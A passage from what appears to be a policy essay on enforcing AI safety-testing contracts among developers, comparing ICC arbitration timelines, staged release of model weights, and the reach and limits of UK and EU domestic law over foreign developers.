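| Award under ICC's highly expedited procedure | 3 months from the first case conference |
| Award under its expedited procedure | 6 months from the first case conference |
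| Award under its ordinary procedure | 23 months (the median in 2025) |
| Chinese court's decision on enforcing an award | Within 180 days in 46 per cent of cases |

The three-month procedure is new. Akin's *International Arbitration* explains that a single arbitrator decides the case and that both sides must opt in, which they can do in the contract. The law firm Watson Farley & Williams says the award is final and enforceable under the New York Convention. The procedure is meant for simple disputes, so it would suit the question of whether Liushu had a notice of completion, but not a dispute over what data Liushu had trained on. The six-month procedure is more established, and in 2025 arbitrators delivered 65 per cent of its awards roughly on time. With the ordinary procedure and six months in a Chinese court, the charity would wait almost two and a half years, by which time Liushu's model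 would be obsolete.

Speed matters less if the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Anthropic's two models became unavailable worldwide on the day the government's order arrived, and an arbitrator's order could in principle have the same effect. After a developer publishes the weights, an order can remove the official copy but not those on other people's machines. The contract should therefore treat the two kinds of release differently. A developer could first offer a model through its own servers for 90 days, and publish the weights only if the laboratory found no serious problem in that time. An award under the fastest procedure might then arrive before the weights were published. Liushu would object that it competes with richer American companies by offering free downloads, so the other parties might have to concede something elsewhere in return for this term.

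### Reaching foreign developers through domestic law

A government can regulate what Liushu sells in its territory without Liushu's signature. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, recommended that Britain use this power in a law it was then preparing. They expected a "London Effect", in which foreign developers adopt British rules elsewhere too. They also proposed covering any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, even if it did no business there. Under their proposal, Britain would rely on foreign regulators' assurances where these were credible.

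Such a law has clear advantages over the contract. It binds developers that would never sign, including the reckless outsider, and developers cannot amend it by agreement. A regulator can act without proving a loss or waiting for a tribunal. The EU AI Act already works this way.

This power is limited, however, by how much the European market is worth to the developer. If Liushu makes a profit of $50 million a year in Europe and could earn $200 million by skipping a test, it would rather leave Europe for a year than wait. The EU could fine it, but courts generally refuse to enforce another state's fines, so the Commission could collect only from Liushu's assets in Europe. The private contract reaches further in this one respect, because a treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce arbitral awards but not European fines.

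Developers that give away their model weights are even harder to bind, because they may have no local sales to lose. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering them free evaluations and safety certification. That might attract a small developer that wants European or British customers to trust its model, but it would not constrain one that did not care about their trust.

A domestic law could also make the contract more attractive. If the British or European regulator accepted the laboratory's notice of completion as evidence that a model met its rules, the three developers could use one test for several markets. If Liushu then released an untested model, it would lose that benefit as well as its $400 million.
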